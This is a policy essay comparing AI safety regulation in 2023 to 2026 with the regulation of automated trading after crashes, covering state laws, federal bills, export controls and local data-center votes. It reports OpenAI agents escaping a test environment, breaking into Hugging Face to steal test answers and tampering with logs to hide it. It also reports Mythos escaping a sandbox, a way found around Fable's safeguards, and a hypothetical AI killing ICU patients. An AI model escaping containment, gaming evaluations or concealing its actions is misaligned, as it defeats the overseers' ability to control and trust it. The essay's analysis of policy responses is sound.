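Some of these measures could go under more than one heading. The Illinois law requires audits as well as reports, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast AI improves. The lack of a tax is a real difference from trading, where the prospect of revenue kept the idea of a tax under discussion for decades.

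### The pause letter and the California veto

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but companies kept training stronger models and no government stopped them.

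The signers also asked for outside audits, regulators dedicated to AI, and liability for harm caused by AI. Legislators later took up several of these ideas, so the signers had more success with safeguards than with the pause. A 2025 statement from the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it had public support and scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. More than 134,000 people signed it.

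California's SB 1047 was much milder than a pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to turn off the models they controlled. It would also have created a state board to oversee such models. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, warning that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state.

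Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for trivial tasks.

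The New York Stock Exchange had made a similar argument when it repealed its collar. Newsom's objection, like the exchange's, could have justified a broader rule. A year later he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which also applied only to developers of the largest models but required much less of them, so his concern about singling out large models was not decisive.

### State reporting laws and the European delay

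California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

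None of these three laws limits how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may release the next one. In that respect, the laws resemble the order checks and audit trail that followed the Flash Crash. But the laws set firm deadlines, unlike the 1990 provision on identifying large traders.

The laws passed despite federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws and replace them with a single federal policy. The White House had delayed and revised an earlier draft after many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

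The lawmakers behind all three laws now want to go further. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener and colleagues from New York and Illinois urged AI companies to agree, with independent checks, to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Like the signers of the pause letter, they asked the companies to act voluntarily. The Wall Street firms that gave up index arbitrage in May 1988 also acted voluntarily, but each could stop without waiting for its rivals.

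The European Union had gone further than the American states by passing its AI Act, which puts detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images. That ban took effect within months, perhaps because, like the ban on spoofing in futures markets, it prohibits a specific abuse that few legitimate businesses would defend. It is too early to say whether the postponed duties have failed, since the EU also delayed MiFID II before applying it.

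### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The clearest exception to the pattern in trading came from an administration that had promised light regulation. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at computer security, including finding ways to break into systems. On June 2 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

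Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the controls ended all public access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic restored access on July 1 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

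The effect on other companies lasted longer. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The center accepts some restrictions on dangerous models, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies appeal to a court.

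A government restricted some of the world's most advanced AI products within days, against a wealthy industry. It could do so because it did not have to win a vote in Congress, publish a proposal, or answer comments. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The SEC lacked this freedom under section 6 of the Market Reform Act, which required it to make difficult findings first. China's securities regulator had such freedom, and it too could act quickly and reverse itself within days.

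The industry disliked the uncertainty. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some companies that had supported Trump's hands-off approach began to miss the kind of regulation that President Biden had favored. With a published rule, a company would at least know what it had to do before a launch. Trading firms had less reason to want such rules, because the SEC and the CFTC never suddenly ordered a leading firm to switch off its algorithms.

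### The bills before Congress

Congress moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

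The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had sponsors from both parties. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December there were two stronger proposals and a revised version of the act from Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had cosponsored the original. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

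| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| Limits on how fast AI improves | No | No | Regulator may require them |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes, one |

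The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the speed of AI development. Officials could require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the resources it puts into developing new models. They could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long time given the pace of AI.

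Companies were also writing their own proposals. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

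These conditions resemble those in section 6 of the Market Reform Act. Anthropic's draft was less demanding in that officials would not have to show that a model had already done harm. But the Commerce Department would need a judge's agreement before it could act, while the SEC could have restrained a trading practice first and defended its decision in court later. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

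Critics also disliked the testing provisions. Evaluators would have to register with the government but would not need a license, and the companies they tested could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Walter Mattli had a similar worry about exchanges that police their own best customers.

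The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that some of its ideas about pacing AI were too new to legislate. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defense but answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

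While Congress debated, the White House's AI task force gave leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline falls more than a year before the Illinois audits begin.

### Local votes and school bans

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. Voters sided against the data centers in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

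Mancur Olson's theory helps explain why these restrictions passed. Investors each lose only a little to fast traders, but a data center's neighbors can see the building and may blame it for their bills, so each has a strong reason to vote. A ballot measure also avoids the committees, agencies and private negotiations in which the financial industry did well. A company's threat to build elsewhere does little to sway people who want it to build elsewhere. But a local ban does not slow AI if the company follows through.

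The two largest American school districts restricted AI in September 2026. New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The districts set rules for their own classrooms, much as the banks on the bond-trading platform MTS kept high-frequency traders off it, and neither group needed a new national law. A district can ban a tool without proving that it harms students everywhere, but students can still use it at home.

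### Which of the industry's arguments are old

The warning that rules will slow innovation is among the most familiar arguments against them. Even the 1988 task force had praised trading across markets as an innovation. Panelists at a securities traders' conference warned that the SEC's 2023 proposal could slow innovation, according to American Banker's *SEC proposal could slow innovation in trading, panel says*, and OpenAI made the same argument against SB 1047. Supporters of AI rules now promise to protect innovation too. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, said it would work "without undermining American innovation". The warning alone is not enough to establish that a particular rule does more harm than good. Defenders of high-frequency trading could at least cite narrower spreads as evidence of a benefit.

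The argument about foreign competition has changed more. Wendy Gramm of the CFTC warned in 1988 that higher margins would drive futures trading abroad, and in 2023 SIFMA warned that the SEC's proposal could endanger "the preeminence of the U.S. securities markets". OpenAI's prediction that engineers would leave California was also about business moving away. But OpenAI added that the country needed a clear federal framework to keep its advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor similarly thought the release limits of June 2026 could help Chinese companies sell competing models. This fear does not depend on any American company leaving. A government can try to tax or regulate its own firms wherever they trade, as the European Commission proposed to do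 with its transaction tax, but it cannot slow a rival country's laboratories that way.

Opponents of detailed rules also asked for flexible principles in both debates. Heath Tarbert justified withdrawing Reg AT partly because its list of controls would soon be out of date. In 2023 Peirce accused the SEC of replacing principles with "overly prescriptive rules", and Peirce (2025) asked how the agency could keep any guidance on AI from quickly becoming outdated. Some people who wanted more oversight of trading accept part of this argument. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawing Reg AT, told a 2025 forum that technology-neutral principles remain essential, according to Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*. But the trading record gives a reason for caution about flexible principles, because the ones that replaced Reg AT mostly restated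 what exchanges already did.

Trade secrets were central to the fight over source code in Reg AT, but they have mattered less so far in disputes over AI rules. SIFMA's main objections to the SEC's 2023 proposal did not include them, and laws like SB 53 let a company describe its safety measures without handing over its model. Trade secrets may become an issue again if Congress takes up the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone else could use them.

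## Whether AI will follow the same course

If AI follows the course of automated trading, a serious accident will lead governments to require reports, audits and shutdown switches, but to set few lasting limits on how fast companies develop or release models. People who study AI policy disagree about how likely this is. Few of them discuss trading, so connecting their arguments to the market crashes mostly requires inference.

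### The hacking incident of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

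The head of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). According to this testimony, the agents then spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety testing company Apollo Research, told the hearing, "These are our warning shots."

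Politicians responded quickly. In early August, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Senators from both parties also sent questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House's new task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for hiring outside auditors, setting control standards and holding board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord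 is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

These measures resemble the safeguards that followed the Flash Crash, except that the SEC's rules were binding. But less than six months have passed, and Congress is still considering bills that would let the government block a model.

### Why a crisis may produce only cheap rules

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change policy when people recognize a problem at the same time as experts have a workable solution ready and the political mood favors action. This opens a "policy window", which may soon close.

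The trading record fits this model fairly well. In 1988 the exchanges could adopt circuit breakers through their own rules, while creating a single regulator required an act of Congress, and prices had calmed down before Congress took up the question. In 2010 Congress passed its main financial reform after the Flash Crash but before the official account of its causes. A rule that is ready and costs the industry little has an advantage when time is short. However, the New York Stock Exchange also adopted its collar during such a window, and the collar did not last. Kingdon's model is better at explaining which rules governments adopt than which ones they keep.

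Some AI safeguards were ready by July 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the White House was already reviewing a plan for a standards body modeled on FINRA, which inspects brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, with voluntary membership at first. A weak law could prevent a stronger one from passing. In October Hashim wrote that the policy window "feels wide open" and that Anthropic's draft bill could "slam it shut".

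Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people who want to slow AI should not wait for warning shots. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs machines in intensive care and decides that thousands of patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames the deaths on a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Elmore thinks a disaster changes minds only if people already understand what it would mean and can see what to do next, so campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand.

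Recent events give this argument some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several incidents before July 2026 that drew little response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful hacking operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document. The article suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance.

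Even a disaster that everyone notices may not make people want less AI. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because leading American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. After the 1987 crash, the task force similarly blamed part of the damage on the fact that arbitrageurs couldn't trade.

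### Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

Other disasters show that a warning can lead governments to act. In April 1986 the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had negotiated two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, and the world has since phased out 98 percent of them.

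The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no treaty. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding international plan. Five conditions help explain why the responses to accidents differ: an institution that can act, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready remedy.

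| Condition | October 1987 | May 2010 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution able to act | Two agencies, neither responsible for the whole market | The same two agencies, which investigated together | No dedicated federal AI regulator |
| Clear cause | Official studies disagreed | Staff findings after almost five months, an arrest after nearly five years | OpenAI identified its own models within five days |
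| Harm across borders | Yes, markets fell around the world | Little | Little |
| Political agreement | SEC and CFTC disagreed, as did their committees in Congress | Agreement on a broad reform law, but only a study of HFT | Concern in both parties, but division over slowing AI |
| Remedy ready | Circuit breakers | Price bands and order checks | Audits and incident reports |

None of the three events met every condition. The conditions concern treaties, so they are only a rough guide to national rules, which countries can adopt even when no harm occurs abroad. All the remedies that were ready were safeguards. Campaigners had proposed a pause in AI development in 2023, but a pause that requires rival companies or countries to stop together is much harder to put into effect than an audit.

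Of these cases, the ozone agreement best supports restrictions, because it phased out products that companies were selling. The chemical industry had lobbied against controls for ten years, but changed its position after DuPont developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. High-frequency traders had no comparable substitute for speed, and AI companies do not seem to have one for more powerful models.

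### Slowing the machines

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is one of the few writers to connect the Flash Crash with AI. In *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020), he argues that machines can act too quickly for laws written for people. Slowing machines down may be the only way to keep using those laws, but it could remove what makes fast systems valuable. He calls this approach "unsustainable" because computers are unlikely to stop getting faster. He expects governments to need new rules and institutions, and some help from AI in enforcing the law.

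The history of trading rules supports part of this argument. Singapore introduced circuit breakers in 2014 and Hong Kong did in 2016, while the proposal for half-second resting times was not adopted. But the Investors Exchange and Eurex have kept short delays for years, so a delay can last if an exchange finds it useful.

Chesterman was writing about how fast machines process information, not how fast companies invent new machines. The argument therefore applies better to a rule that makes an AI agent wait for human approval than to one that delays the release of a new model, because the delay does not make the model run slower once people can use it.

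### Technologies that governments gave up

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about whether technologies can be held back. He has collected dozens of cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned a promising technology. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because they were expensive and dangerous. It also stopped trying to use the weather as a weapon after the Vietnam War, when governments banned the practice by treaty. Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a bomb.

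Maas also argues that the historical record is biased, because dangerous weapons that nobody built get far less attention than those that somebody did. People may also later assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers gave it up for other reasons.

Maas concedes that most of these examples differ from AI in an important way, because they had no paying customers. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that a single institution controlled, or that took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI companies sell each new model while they develop the next. High-frequency trading also made money from the start, so in this respect AI is closer to trading than to a nuclear-powered aircraft.

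American nuclear power is a better counterexample, because it was a commercial industry. The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. Utilities canceled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. Officials responded to the accident largely with safeguards, such as better operator training and better emergency plans, which made reactors safer but also more expensive. Rules can therefore restrict a technology even when officials don't intend them to.

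The accident was only one cause. Utilities had begun canceling reactors some years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. A reactor also takes years to build, on a site its neighbors can see, and cannot open without a license. The data centers that train AI are similarly visible, which may be why local voters have been able to block them. An existing model is much easier to copy and move than a reactor or a data center.

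### How AI differs from trading

AI gets more public attention than index arbitrage or order cancellations ever did. A poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow it. If Pepper Culpepper is right that business does best on issues that voters ignore, AI companies should find it harder to get their way than trading firms did.

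But popular support did not save the European transaction tax, and opposition to new technology has often failed. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. At most a few thousand people took part, out of as many as a million in the industry, and far more people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. The article acknowledges that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals, who have more political influence than weavers did. It still predicts that most people will welcome lower legal fees.

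A second difference is that AI may be easier to control. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they need large numbers of specialized chips. A government that restricts the chips can slow development without inspecting anyone's software.

The difference between AI and high-frequency trading is smaller than it looks. High-frequency trading was also concentrated in a few firms, and every firm had to send its orders through an exchange or a similar platform, where regulators could have slowed trading. An industry with few firms can also organize more easily, as Mancur Olson's theory predicts. AI chips are hard to track. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

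The harm from AI may also last longer. Prices soon recovered after the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo the theft of personal data. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole records, including those of domestic violence victims. However, *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites this attack as one that policymakers mostly ignored. The 1987 crash likewise caused lasting losses without leading to lasting restrictions. Lasting harm strengthens the case for action, but people still have to notice the harm and agree on its cause.

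AI companies also warn the public about their own products, which trading firms rarely did. In December 2026, two of OpenAI's founders called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Legislators who want to regulate AI can therefore quote the industry's leaders.

Skeptics see these warnings partly as advertising. Lawfare applies to them the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps promote its products. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hold back smaller rivals. A warning can be both sincere and good for business, but its sincerity is easier to judge when a company has to choose between specific rules. Critics thought Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than one already before Congress.

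Another difference is the fear of falling behind China, which makes restrictions on AI less likely. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the September hearing. Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. An article on Representative Sam Liccardo's website, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, warns that slowing down would let China write "the rules for the next century". Senator Ruben Gallego replied that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, was unlikely to leave AI agents uncontrolled. If he is right, China might restrict AI for its own reasons, but it would not necessarily develop AI more slowly.

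Regulators may also have less time to act on AI. Hobbhahn told senators that companies could fully automate AI research within two years. The CFTC withdrew Reg AT almost seven years after it first asked questions about automated trading. Trading firms became faster during those years, but the basic problem stayed the same, whereas a rule written for today's AI models might be obsolete before it took effect.

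### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of the trading record give different reasons to expect AI restrictions to fail, so they can be tested against what happens next. These predictions are inferences from the trading cases, since the people who proposed the explanations were mostly not writing about AI.

| Explanation | What it predicts after a serious AI incident | What would count against it |
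|---|---|---|
| The industry's power decided the outcome | Rules that developers can live with pass. Costly limits fail unless some powerful companies want them. | A costly limit passes and lasts although the leading developers and their allies oppose it. |
| The restrictions were poor remedies | Broad or badly aimed limits fail. A limit that fits the danger passes and lasts. | A well-designed limit with good evidence behind it fails, or a crude one lasts for years. |
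| The useful rules were adopted | Governments require reports, audits and shutdown switches, and later incidents do less damage. | Serious incidents continue despite these rules, and governments still reject limits. |

If Congress responds to the July incident only with reporting and shutdown rules, its response will be consistent with all three explanations. Such rules already have some support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee favors a "kill switch". The response to a second serious accident, after the safeguards are in place, would reveal more about which explanation is right. If governments then limit the systems responsible, that would support the view that governments adopt whatever rules prove useful. If they only ask for better reports, the industry's power becomes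 a more likely explanation.

Knowing how hard companies fight each proposal would also help. If independent audits pass and limits on deployment do not, even though companies fought both equally hard, lobbying alone cannot explain the difference. If companies welcomed the audits and fought only the limits, the same result would again fit more than one explanation.

The export controls on Anthropic's two models have already partly tested these predictions. The government imposed a costly restriction on a leading developer within days, which the theory of industry power does not predict well. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks. Kahn and Forlini report that it came after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened those safeguards and agreed to help develop a way to grade such weaknesses.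 A safeguard thus replaced a restriction, much as in trading, although the government may simply have got what it wanted.

Passing a law would not be enough to show that AI will take a different course from automated trading. The SEC seems never to have used the power over program trading that Congress gave it in 1990. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, its limits on the growth of AI capabilities could also go unused. A limit on deployment would be stronger evidence if officials enforced it and it survived a lawsuit and a change of president.

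### Inferring from three crashes

Three crashes are very few to base a prediction on. If governments adopted lasting restrictions after half of all crises, there would still be about a one in eight chance that three crises in a row led to none. If they did so after three crises in ten, the chance would be about one in three. The trading record is therefore good evidence against the idea that crises nearly always lead to lasting restrictions, but it can't show that they rarely do.

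The three crashes are also not separate tests, because the same two American agencies dealt with all of them and automated trading did not cause the 2008 crisis. The evidence comes mainly from the United States and Europe and leaves out China and India, which kept some of their restrictions.

A history that starts in 1987 leaves out the crash of 1929, after which Congress created the SEC and transformed stock market regulation. That crash came before computers, so it isn't direct evidence about restricting automation. But it did far more harm than the Flash Crash, and the political response was much larger. No trading case is comparable in size to the AI disasters that worry people most, which would be worse than any of these crashes.
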